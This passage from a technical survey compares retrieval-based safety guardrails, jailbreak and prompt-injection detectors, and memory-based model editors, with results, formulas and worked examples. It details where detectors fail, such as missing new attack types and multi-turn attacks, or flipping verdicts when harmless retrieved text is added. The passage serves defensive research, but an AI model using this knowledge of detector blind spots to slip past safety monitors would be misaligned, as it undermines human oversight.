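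$$Q_\delta\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)\ge\tau,$$

where the left side is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. Formally, it is the value that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with probability $1-\delta$, starting from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. With $\delta$ at 5%, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions gets 0.22, and a rule with twenty gets 0.87, though both have been right every time. A mistaken report thus has little effect until other reports agree with it.

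Where nearby reports disagree, the system writes narrower rules for each side and shows them with their counts, without applying this check. Kim and colleagues report that the method stayed robust with 20% of the reported labels flipped. The check slows the system's response, since a general rule drawn from a single correct report also has to wait. In Class-RAG, a new entry takes full effect as soon as it is in the index, whether its label is right or wrong.

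### Systems that went back to counting

Other successors removed the judging model. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) proposed Retrieval Augmented Rejection for chatbots that already search a document collection before answering. The operator adds "negative documents", which describe malicious intentions, to the collection. The system refuses a question if enough of these documents appear in the search results or if one ranks high enough.

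On harmful and harmless questions from the HarmfulQA dataset, RAR blocked 88.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals. But it also blocked 27% of the harmless ones, compared with about 7% for Claude, and its F1 score was lower, at 0.788 against 0.822. Many of these false alarms probably occurred because the harmless questions were on the same topics as harmful ones. For example, a negative document about tricking patients into experimental treatment may well be close to a question about the ethical principles of medicine.

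Coverage was also unusually good in this test, because the researchers had a language model write a negative document for each of the dataset's 98 subtopics, and the test questions came from the same subtopics. They name coverage as the method's key limitation. But correcting a false alarm is more direct than in Class-RAG, because a new harmless document can push a negative one out of the results, and there is no judging model to override the count.

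*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes CaseLaw, a later and much larger system built to moderate posts on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. A model called NoteCap first rewrites each post as a structured record containing its topic, main claim and most suspicious passages. The system embeds the record and retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts as a vote only if the match reaches that threshold. The system then applies the label with the most votes. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human moderator, whereas Class-RAG would have judged it using four poorly matching examples.

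The main experiment used posts that set men and women against each other, labelled with four levels of risk. A policy change then added exemptions, for example for factual accounts of one person's behaviour, and changed the labels of 20% of the posts. Averaged over the four levels, CaseLaw's recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a Class-RAG system's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. Class-RAG seems to have adapted very little, since a moderator that ignored the new policy would lose about a fifth of its correct answers, which would have left Class-RAG at roughly 63%. A fine-tuned model without stored examples did about as badly, falling from 76.6% to 65.6%.

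Lu and colleagues describe the store of their Class-RAG system as editable. If the store received the new labels, the result fits the flipped-label test well, because the exemptions all moved posts to lower levels of risk, and Class-RAG's judging model was less likely to follow its examples in that direction. A vote follows its examples in either direction, so it has no protection against mislabelled entries. CaseLaw relies on human audits instead, and moderators admit a batch of new cases only if at least 95% of a sample have the right label.

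CaseLaw also prepares its inputs differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that voting is better than judging. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, CaseLaw recognised 68.8% of safe posts when it embedded the raw text and 88.0% when it embedded NoteCap's records. Much of its advantage may come from embedding those records instead of the raw text.

CaseLaw also provides better evidence than Class-RAG on what makes a good store. Its F1, averaged over the four levels, rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 72.3% with 5,000, 78.4% with 20,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. But when the researchers kept 40,000 cases and made three quarters of them near-duplicates of others, F1 fell to 69.5%, which is worse than with 5,000 ordinary cases, because several copies of one case can fill the 16 places and outvote everything else. F1 fell to a similar level, 69.3%, when the most common label had eight times as many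 cases as the rarest, and the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Class-RAG avoids this imbalance by retrieving equal numbers of examples for each label, but near-duplicates could still fill both places reserved for a label.

### Irrelevant text in the judging model's input

In a system that keeps a judging model, the quality of the retrieved text also matters because the model may react to text that has no bearing on the decision. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this on five language models acting as guardrails (three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models). Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five passages that a keyword search had found in Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so they should not have changed the verdict.

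The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, from about 3% for the most stable guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. The researchers also had the guardrails judge 54,179 answers by eight language models, with and without the passages beside the user's request, and 8.4% of verdicts changed. They checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

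A single passage caused most of the effect, and going up to ten added little. Unrelated text also changed a substantial number of verdicts. When the team replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages, three of the five guardrails changed fewer verdicts on requests, but Llama Guard 4 changed more and Llama Guard 2 slightly more. On answers, random passages reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only 1.4 to 2.6 points for four guardrails.

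Part of the effect may come from the template the researchers used to combine the passages with the request, which includes an instruction to answer the question from the documents. They didn't test the template without passages. A reaction to the template would also explain why one passage had nearly as much effect as ten.

Encyclopedia text seems to push guardrails towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms and hides some real harm. On 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Simple remedies didn't remove the problem. More reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts for the larger gpt-oss model by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. An instruction to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the number of changes for three of the five guardrails on requests, but for four of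 the five it raised the share of changes that were for the worse.

These guardrails weren't trained to use retrieved text, and the passages had no labels, so the 10.9% can't be applied directly to Class-RAG. Still, the study makes Class-RAG's poor results with badly matched examples easier to understand.

An AI content moderator can wrongly flag more harmless posts when its examples are chosen by similarity than when they are chosen at random. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave ten models examples of past decisions by the moderators of the social network Bluesky. Each model saw ten posts for each of nine kinds of violation, and ten safe posts. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the models wrongly flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones when the examples were the most typical of each label, 17.2% when they were random, and 28.7% when they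 were the most similar to the post being judged.

About half of the extra errors were false alarms for one label, "rude", which rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the nearest ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models matched superficial cues, such as shared words. The safe examples probably made this worse, because they all came from verified accounts of organisations such as news media, universities and governments. A casual post with a swear word in it has close neighbours among the posts labelled "rude" but none among the safe examples, and a better search makes this gap more harmful. The error rate also depended on the judging model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged under 6% of posts with any choice of examples, whereas the older Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% with typical examples and 55.1% with the nearest.

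Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, address both problems. Each entry in their store describes an attack strategy, the conditions for blocking it, and similar-looking requests that the guardrail should allow, so the system never retrieves an unsafe example without its harmless counterpart. The system deliberately retrieves more entries than it needs. A separate model call then checks whether each one applies to the request, based on meaning instead of distance, and discards those that don't before the judging model sees them.

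On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents with harmless counterparts, the system refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks. Other guardrails with an updatable memory refused 28% to 53%, and guardrails with fixed rules or weights refused 73% to 85%. Choi and colleagues also planted poisoned entries in the store, which changed the success rate of attacks by less than one percentage point. The refusal figures are for the complete system, so they don't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the paired entries. The store also started with 32 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts from AgentHarm itself, so the system, like Class-RAG with its added entries, had examples from the benchmark it was tested on.

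## Detectors that meet attack types missing from their examples

A store can only hold attacks that someone has already seen. To catch new kinds of attack, a detector can store only harmless examples and flag every input unlike them, but it will then also flag new kinds of harmless request. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, measured this problem in models that read text and images. Their remedy, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), also stores attacks and compares an input's distances to the two sets.

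### Harmless inputs that look like attacks

The team started from JailDAM, a 2025 detector that learns only from harmless data. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. The error serves the same purpose as distance from stored harmless examples.

Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on MM-Vet, a set of general questions about images, and tested it on attacks and held-out MM-Vet questions. Its AUROC was 0.91, but fell to 0.71 when they added harmless questions about medical images and harmless plain text instructions, both of which were unfamiliar to the detector. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the familiar questions, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so by this measure the medical questions looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

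Precision also fell, from 0.95 to 0.57, while recall stayed near 0.95. Some of that drop occurred because the test had more harmless inputs, which gave the detector more chances to raise false alarms. The AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of harmless and harmful inputs, so it is better evidence here.

The problem doesn't show up in a test whose harmless inputs are all familiar. On the test JailDAM's developers designed, even a detector that only measured distance from harmless examples, using the activations of the open model LLaVA, reached an AUROC of 0.994.

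### How KCD compares two distances

KCD reads the activation at the last token of the input, in a middle layer, before the model starts to answer. A small network then reduces this vector from about 4,000 numbers to 256. Hua and colleagues trained the network to minimise $L_{\text{data}}+5L_{\text{sep}}$, where

$$L_{\text{data}}=\sum_{\text{same dataset}}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert+\sum_{\text{different datasets}}\max(0,\,m_d-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert),$$

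$$L_{\text{sep}}=\max(0,\,m_s-\lVert \mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{attack}}\rVert).$$

The vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the network's outputs for two training inputs, and each $\mu$ is the average output for one class. The first term pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets at least $m_d$ apart. The second pushes the two class averages at least $m_s$ apart. KCD scales the result to length 1 and computes

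$$s(x)=d_{50}^{\text{harmless}}(x)-d_{50}^{\text{attack}}(x),$$

where each $d_{50}$ is the straight-line distance to the 50th nearest entry of that class. Using the 50th entry instead of the nearest keeps a few odd or mislabelled entries from deciding the result. KCD flags the input if $s$ exceeds a threshold, which the team set on part of the training data.

Its counterpart, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD), summarises each training dataset by its mean and covariance instead of storing individual entries. It measures an input's distance to each dataset, scaled by the dataset's spread in each direction. It then subtracts the distance to the nearest attack dataset from the distance to the nearest harmless one.

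To see what the subtraction does, suppose the entries lie on a circle of radius 1, with all the harmless ones at 0 degrees and all the attacks at 90. One detector flags anything more than 0.8 from the harmless entries, and the other flags anything with a positive $s$.

| Input | Distance to harmless entries | Distance to attacks | Harmless distance alone | Difference $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless request, 10° | 0.17 | 1.29 | pass | −1.11, pass |
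| Unfamiliar harmless request, 300° | 1.00 | 1.93 | flag | −0.93, pass |
| Attack of a stored type, 80° | 1.29 | 0.17 | flag | 1.11, flag |
| Attack of a new type, 230° | 1.81 | 1.88 | flag | −0.07, pass |

Subtracting the distance to the attacks removes the false alarm at 300 degrees, because that request is even further from the attacks than from the harmless entries. But it also makes KCD miss the new attack at 230 degrees. That input is nearly as far from both sets as a point on the circle can be, so a small difference between two large distances determines whether KCD flags it. At 220 degrees, the score would be +0.07 and KCD would flag the input.

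Lowering the threshold would catch the attack at 230 degrees, but it would also flag every harmless request at 230 degrees. KCD can't separate the two because inputs with the same pair of distances get the same score. A second check could send inputs to a person when both distances are large, as CaseLaw does when no stored case is close enough. KCD has no such check, and Hua and colleagues intend inputs far from the attacks to count as harmless even if they are unlike the harmless examples.

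The defence of KCD's subtraction uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most attacks flags inputs with a high ratio $p(x\mid\text{attack})/p(x\mid\text{harmless})$, and distances to neighbours give a rough estimate of these two likelihoods. But the estimated likelihood ratio depends on the ratio of the distances, while KCD uses their difference. An input at distance 0.10 from the harmless examples and 0.05 from the attacks gets the same score as one at 1.85 and 1.80, although only the first is twice as close to the attacks. A more serious limit is that the lemma's guarantee covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as the stored ones, so it doesn't extend to a new type.

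### Results on held-out attacks

Hua and colleagues trained KCD on 1,000 harmless inputs and 1,000 attacks. The harmless test inputs, which included photographs with questions about them and prompts that only sound dangerous, all came from datasets not used in training. Most of the test attacks did too. The rest came from JailbreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). The team trained on two of its attack families and tested on a third, which presents requests as text inside images.

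These are the results on LLaVA. The figures for KCD and MCD are averages over 20 training runs.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCD | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| MCD | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| JailDAM, harmless data only | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for attacks | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| HiddenDetect (monitors activations) | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
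| JailGuard (compares answers to altered inputs) | 86.0% | 35.3% | 0.778 |
| GradSafe (compares gradients with those of unsafe prompts) | 96.9% | 64.9% | 0.754 |

Comparing the two versions of JailDAM isolates the effect of adding a model of attacks. The addition raised detection by 23 points but lowered false alarms by less than 3 points, even though reducing false alarms was the main argument for it. AUROC also rose, so a different threshold could trade some of the added detection for fewer false alarms.

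The held-out family supplied only 150 of the 900 test attacks, so the 94.1% mostly measures performance on new datasets, some of which contain familiar kinds of attack. The false-alarm rate is also high for a deployed system. If one input in a hundred were an attack, KCD would raise about eleven false alarms for each attack it caught. On another model, Qwen2.5-VL, KCD flagged 17.8% of harmless inputs at the best layer.

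In another test, KCD largely missed attacks that spread a harmful aim over several turns of conversation. These attacks start with requests that seem harmless, so they are close to the harmless entries. With no such attacks in its training examples, KCD's accuracy on them was about 11%. Accuracy rose sharply after the team added 5 to 10 examples.

The gain from those few examples probably came from retraining the projection, which moved such conversations towards the attacks. The examples can't have worked simply as new entries in the store, because KCD measures the distance to the 50th nearest attack and ten new entries are too few to supply the 50th. If retraining did produce the gain, an operator can't fix a coverage gap in KCD just by adding a handful of entries, as Class-RAG's operators can.

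### SALLIE and a second test of KCD

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) drops both the learned projection and the comparison of distances. The detector, which the software company Intuit released in April 2026, stores last-token activations from about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks, including both text and images. At each of several layers, it finds the 3 to 11 nearest entries by cosine similarity and calculates the share that are attacks. It averages these shares across the layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. Like kNNGuard's score, the average does not depend on how far away the neighbours are.

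Some of SALLIE's test attacks resemble its stored ones. All 600 text-based prompt injections in the test came from a benchmark that also supplied 10,000 stored injections, though the samples don't overlap. The test's image jailbreaks came from FigStep, the source of the attack family that Hua and colleagues held out. SALLIE's store contains 6,000 image jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28K, which includes that family, and the paper doesn't mention excluding it. The clearest test of novelty uses 140 prompt injections from the Astra benchmark, which the researchers turned into images in a style absent from the store.

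SALLIE caught all of those 140 when it used activations from Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and none when it used Google's Gemma-3, although the store was built from the same inputs. The thresholds may explain part of this difference, since an image needed 95% of the votes to trigger the detector on Gemma and only 6% on Phi. But a version for Phi with a threshold of 68% still missed only 16 of all 646 image attacks. Even on the familiar benchmark, SALLIE with Phi missed 32% of text injections, compared with 39% of text jailbreaks from a new benchmark.

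Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar harmless inputs, as it did with the 6% threshold. Azov and colleagues chose each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. On Phi, SALLIE with the 6% threshold flagged 10.7% of the harmless test images, and 37% of those from one small dataset. The harmless validation images had all come from a single dataset, so the threshold fitted that dataset rather than harmless images in general. With the 68% threshold and slightly different settings, SALLIE flagged none of the 460 harmless test images.

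KCD did much worse in their tests than in the original paper. When they used KCD's own rule to choose a threshold from their validation data, it flagged 93% of harmless images on Phi and 94% on Gemma. Under the stricter 0.1% rule, it flagged 9% and 34%. Hua and colleagues suggest that operators can calibrate the threshold to keep false alarms below 1%, but these results show that a threshold that meets such a limit on validation data may not meet it on new data.

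The developers of a competing method ran this test on smaller models and with different calibration data, so it doesn't overturn the original figures, but it does suggest that those figures depend heavily on the set-up. Training was also unstable. On Gemma's text inputs, three runs that differed only in the random seed had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. Hua and colleagues had also noticed large variation between runs, and blamed the small amount of data used to train the projection.

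Neither detector beat GPT-4.1 Mini, a 2025 OpenAI language model that judged each input without using stored examples. GPT-4.1 Mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs passed. SALLIE's best score was 0.875, and KCD's best average was 0.871.

### The same detector under two kinds of split

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study done at the security company Zenity, measured how much the choice of test data can change a detector's score. The detector was a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each coordinate of an activation and uses no stored examples at run time. Because it takes the same kind of input as KCD and SALLIE, the results still bear on how researchers should test them.

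Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and compared two kinds of test. In the usual kind, the training and test prompts are different samples from the same datasets. In the other, one whole dataset at a time is left out of training and used for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with the usual test and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. On three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

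Part of this fall may come from pooling the scores. Fomin trained a separate classifier for each left-out dataset, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't depend on pooling, and it fell too. The results on Llama for six datasets with official test samples were as follows.

| Dataset | Contents | New samples from a training dataset | Whole dataset left out |
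|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron row directly measures false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when it had trained on other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had not. When whole datasets were left out of training, the false alarm rate averaged 6.8% across all the harmless datasets, or 3.7% at a higher threshold. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, the company's own account of the work, calls this still quite high and recommends using the detector only as part of a larger system.

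One reason for the gap is that detectors can often predict a prompt's label from its source, as in I2P++. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, and Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation 89% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest fall in the table was on a dataset with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. The most direct one, which removed the directions that best identify the datasets, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points.

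KCD's projection is trained to group inputs by dataset, which looks risky in this light. But when Hua and colleagues removed that part of the training objective, KCD's AUROC on their new datasets fell from 0.969 to 0.892. Information about an input's source seems to be both useful and misleading, and it is hard to remove the misleading part without losing the useful part.

Fomin also tested a method similar to MCD, which measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average attack and to the average harmless prompt. With whole datasets left out, its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It raised fewer false alarms than logistic regression on all five purely harmless datasets, with a rate of 7.3% on the Enron emails. But it missed 66% of the attacks in a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, where logistic regression missed 29%. This is the trade-off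 in the circle example, where comparing two distances avoids flagging unfamiliar harmless inputs but also misses unfamiliar attacks.

Leaving a whole category of attack out of training is an even stricter test. Detection of plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in outside content, detection changed by only about one percentage point. Training on other datasets from the same category therefore made a large difference only for plainly harmful requests. Detection also varied widely between datasets in the same category. With only the tested dataset left out, the detector caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

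## A model editor that applies stored corrections within a radius

The guardrails described so far either block a prompt or let it through. A model editor can store a different correction in every entry, so its lookup can also return a correction meant for another question. GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits this risk by giving each entry its own radius around the key and applying the correction only within it. On a small question-answering model, nearly all of GRACE's corrections kept working and other answers barely changed. On later, larger language models, most rephrased questions fell outside every radius. Later model editors have tried to correct the answers to these questions without changing the answers to unrelated ones.

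### How GRACE stores a correction

GRACE works at one chosen layer and never changes the model's weights. When someone reports a wrong answer, GRACE saves the activation that entered the layer and uses it as a key. It then trains a value, a vector that will replace the layer's output. Up to 100 steps of gradient descent adjust this vector until the rest of the model turns it into the right answer. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

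For a new input with activation $h$, the layer's output is

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h,k_i)<\varepsilon_i,\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $k_i$ is the nearest key, $v_i$ its value, $\varepsilon_i$ its radius, $d$ the Euclidean distance and $f$ the original layer. Only the nearest key counts. An input just outside that key's radius gets no correction, even if it is inside the wider radius of a key further away.

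Each new correction can also change the radii already in the store. GRACE finds the nearest key, at distance $d$, and applies one of three rules, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial radius the operator chose.

- If $d>\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_0$, or the store is empty, GRACE adds an entry with radius $\varepsilon_0$.
- If the key is closer than that and has the same right answer, GRACE expands its radius by $\varepsilon_0$ and adds nothing.
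- If the key is closer than that but has a different right answer, GRACE splits the space. It adds an entry and sets both radii to $d/2$.

### The three rules on a line

Suppose activations are points on a line, the initial radius is 1, and the first correction puts a key at 0. Two rephrasings of the corrected question lie at 0.2 and −0.6. Users then report two mistakes on other questions, which need different answers.

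| Event | Radius of the key at 0 | Rephrasing at 0.2 | Rephrasing at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correction, at 0 | 1 | corrected | corrected |
| Conflicting correction at 0.8 | 0.4 | corrected | missed |
| Conflicting correction at −0.3 | 0.15 | missed | missed |

The conflict at 0.8 and the rephrasing at −0.6 are on opposite sides of the key, but a single radius shrinks on both sides. Shrinking the radii also wasn't necessary to separate the two corrections. The lookup uses the nearest key, so the border between them would be at 0.4 even if both radii had stayed at 1.

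The smaller radius makes GRACE less likely to apply a correction in a region where questions with different answers lie close together. If every radius had stayed at 1, the rephrasing at 0.2 would have kept its correction throughout. But the one at −0.6 would have received the correction stored at −0.3, so GRACE would have applied the wrong correction instead of failing to apply one.

Expansion causes the opposite problem. If there is again one key at 0, a user might report a wrong answer to a rephrasing at 1.5. The right answer is the same, so the radius grows to 2 in both directions, and an unrelated question at −1.9 now gets the correction too. If someone reports that mistake, the split rule cuts the radius to 0.95, and the rephrasing at 1.5 loses its correction again.

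GRACE uses only other reported mistakes to determine how far a correction should apply, whereas Jumle's method uses a sample of ordinary text to set its gate.

### The original results

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, all small by current standards. T5, with 60 million parameters, answered short factual questions from the zsRE dataset. BERT sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic. GPT-2 XL wrote biographies, and the corrections replaced false sentences with sentences from Wikipedia.

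After 1,000 corrections, T5 scored an F1 of 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its original test set, down from 0.72 before editing. Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all past corrections scored 0.99 on the corrected questions but 0.27 on the original test set.

| Model | Corrections | Keys | Corrections per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 |
| BERT | 381 | 252 | 1.51 |
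| GPT-2 XL | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 |

T5's small store partly reflects strong generalisation. For example, one key corrected five ways of asking which war Carlos W. Colby fought in. But the 1,000 corrections came from only 200 questions, each in five wordings. GRACE received all five during editing, so it could widen a radius or add a key whenever a wording fell outside the existing radii. The score of 0.96 measures how well GRACE retained wordings it had already processed, and is little evidence of how well it handles new ones.

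The GPT-2 XL figure looks much worse, but it is also a poor measure of generalisation. Two corrections can share a key only if they have the same right answer, and almost every GPT-2 XL correction was a unique sentence. GRACE would have needed over a thousand keys however well its radii covered rephrasings. The BERT figure is more informative because BERT chose between only 11 topics, so 11 keys could in principle have been enough. GRACE needed 252, which suggests that documents on the same topic were often far apart in the layer it used.

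A separate experiment on T5 tested GRACE on wordings it had not processed, by taking ten wordings of each of 1,000 questions, putting half in the stream of corrections and holding back the rest. With an initial radius of 0.1, 60% of the held-back wordings eventually fell within a key's radius, but the store had grown to 547 entries after 1,000 inputs. Larger initial radii let each key cover more of the held-back wordings and kept the store smaller, though they also led to more errors on the original test questions. Corrections covered new wordings best when placed in the middle of T5's encoder and poorly when placed in a late block.

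When a held-out wording fell inside a radius, the stored answer was usually right. The editor's main weakness, even in this favourable test, was therefore failing to apply corrections when it should have.

### Why rephrasings miss in larger models

That weakness was much worse in decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, which compute each token's activation from that token and the ones before it. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran GRACE on two such models with about 7 billion parameters each. They again used zsRE, but each question entered the stream in only one wording, apart from random text placed in front of it. GRACE's scores were as follows.

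| Corrections | LLaMA-2: corrected questions | LLaMA-2: rephrasings | Mistral: corrected questions | Mistral: rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The edited model scored 1.00 on unrelated questions in every case, meaning that it answered them just as the original did. A gate that almost never opens would also get that score. The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the corrections. In one pair that Wang and colleagues print, the correction is about which continent Berkner Island is in, and the unrelated question is about who gets the golden boot in a tie.

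The scores on rephrasings are too low to be explained only by corrections failing to apply. A rephrasing that matches no stored correction gets the unedited model's answer, and the unedited LLaMA-2's reported accuracy on this dataset is 0.36. The score after one correction is also 0.36, as expected if the correction never applied to a rephrasing. The drop to 0.08 means that either some rephrasings received corrections meant for other questions or the researchers used different scoring for the two figures.

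To find the cause, Wang and colleagues made 15 corrections in a row and compared each test question's distance from its nearest key with that key's radius. The radii shrank roughly exponentially as conflicts accumulated, and the rephrasings ended up outside them. When they tried initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, GRACE still covered few rephrasings and left unrelated questions alone.

The split rule explains why even an initial radius of 500 made no difference. With a radius that large, the next correction with a different answer always counts as a conflict, and the split sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, whatever the initial radius was. A rephrasing then misses its correction if it is farther from its key than half that distance. The shrinking radii are only part of the explanation, because they would do little harm if rephrasings lay much closer to their own keys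 than other questions did.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the last token's activation in a decoder-only model represents a question's meaning poorly, and that encoders such as T5's represent it better. The comparison with T5 doesn't establish this, because the original experiment also gave GRACE several wordings of each question.

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, also found that raising GRACE's radius from 1 to 15 on Llama-2 barely improved its score on rephrasings. *CRANE* (June 2026) reports that GRACE has the same weakness on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. GRACE scored 91.2% on the original questions, but 0.2% when the wording changed and 0.3% when a different photograph showed the same subject. Fine-tuning scored between 78% and 97% on all three.

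The distance measure caused part of the problem. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) switched from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity for comparing keys with queries, keeping the layer, the stored values and the matching threshold fixed. After 1,000 zsRE corrections on LLaMA-3.1-8B, this raised the score on rephrasings from 0.07 to 0.33. Their explanation is that an activation's direction reflects the fact in question, while its length varies with the wording.

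### What perfect selection would gain

WISE itself replaces GRACE's keys with a trained gate. It copies one of the model's weight matrices, writes the corrections into the copy, which Wang and colleagues call a side memory, and chooses between copy and original by

$$\Delta(x)=\lVert a(x)\,(W'-W)\rVert,$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation entering the matrix, $W$ is the original and $W'$ the edited copy. A large $\Delta$ means the copy would change the output a lot. Training pushes $\Delta$ above 20 for corrected questions and below 5 for irrelevant text. At run time, WISE uses the copy if $\Delta$ exceeds the smallest value recorded for any correction.

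After 1,000 corrections to LLaMA-2, WISE scored 0.77 on the corrected questions, 0.72 on rephrasings and 1.00 on unrelated questions. It was less accurate than GRACE on the exact wordings but far more accurate on rephrasings.

A version for longer streams keeps several side memories and uses the one with the largest $\Delta$. Wang and colleagues compared it with an oracle version that always receives the right memory. After 3,000 corrections, the average score across corrected questions, rephrasings and unrelated questions was 0.73 with the real selection rule and 0.82 with the oracle. Both scored 1.00 on unrelated questions, which narrows the gap between their averages. Without those questions, the average was about 0.60 with the real rule and 0.725 with the oracle.

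This comparison separates two of the errors from the first section. The difference between 0.60 and 0.725 comes from choosing the wrong memory, and the remaining shortfall comes from the right memory having the wrong effect. Even with the right memory, the model scored only 0.75 on the corrected questions themselves, because the side memory had not stored every correction properly. In one of WISE's failures, the model named "Wime Kaurismäki" as the architect of Lahti Town Hall, but the correction was "Aki Kaurismäki".

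After 3,000 corrections, the selection rule picked the right side memory only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that several memories responded strongly to the same question because the corrections, all from one dataset, were too alike. They then trained each new memory to stay inactive on a sample of the corrections stored in earlier ones. Selection accuracy rose to nearly 88%, and the average score on corrected questions and rephrasings improved by 8.39%.

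In stricter tests, He and colleagues found much lower scores. They had the model generate its whole answer on its own. They say earlier tests supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, so an early mistake couldn't affect later ones. WISE scored 24% on zsRE rephrasings, still the best of the ten editors they tested. Only about 30% of tokens went through the correct memory, counting the choice between the original matrix and the side memories.

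Some later papers report results that assume from the start an oracle that identifies the right correction for each question. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) stores each correction as a small set of weight changes and compresses it, which cuts storage by a factor of 5.2. In the main tests, each question comes with a link to its correction, so the system doesn't have to choose one. The paper states this openly, and it is a fair way to compare storage methods. But the good results at 50,000 corrections don't show that a deployed system could find the right one among them.

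### Whether the trade-off has eased

HoReN, which Fang and colleagues released in May 2026, keeps GRACE's store of keys and values at one layer, but builds each key by averaging activations over roughly the second half of the prompt and scaling the result to length 1. All entries share one cosine threshold. A conflicting correction gets its own entry and doesn't shrink the radius of existing ones.

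Before the lookup, HoReN also moves the query slightly towards the keys it resembles. With the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$, it computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(20\,qK^\top),\qquad q'=\mathrm{norm}\big(0.9\,q+0.1\,\mathrm{norm}(pK)\big),$$

where norm scales a vector to length 1 and softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the highest. If a query has a cosine of 0.82 with one key and nearly all the weight falls on that key, the step raises the cosine to 0.852. That is just enough to pass the threshold of 0.85 that HoReN uses for LLaMA-3.1. An unrelated query spreads its weight over many keys and, according to Fang and colleagues, hardly moves.

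Adding this step raised the score on rephrasings from 0.33 to 0.93. The threshold was the same in both cases, so part of the gain may come from a looser gate, which a lower threshold could also provide. Fang and colleagues prove that if the standard, undamped update is repeated, every query eventually settles among the stored keys, even queries unrelated to any correction. They therefore apply their version only once.

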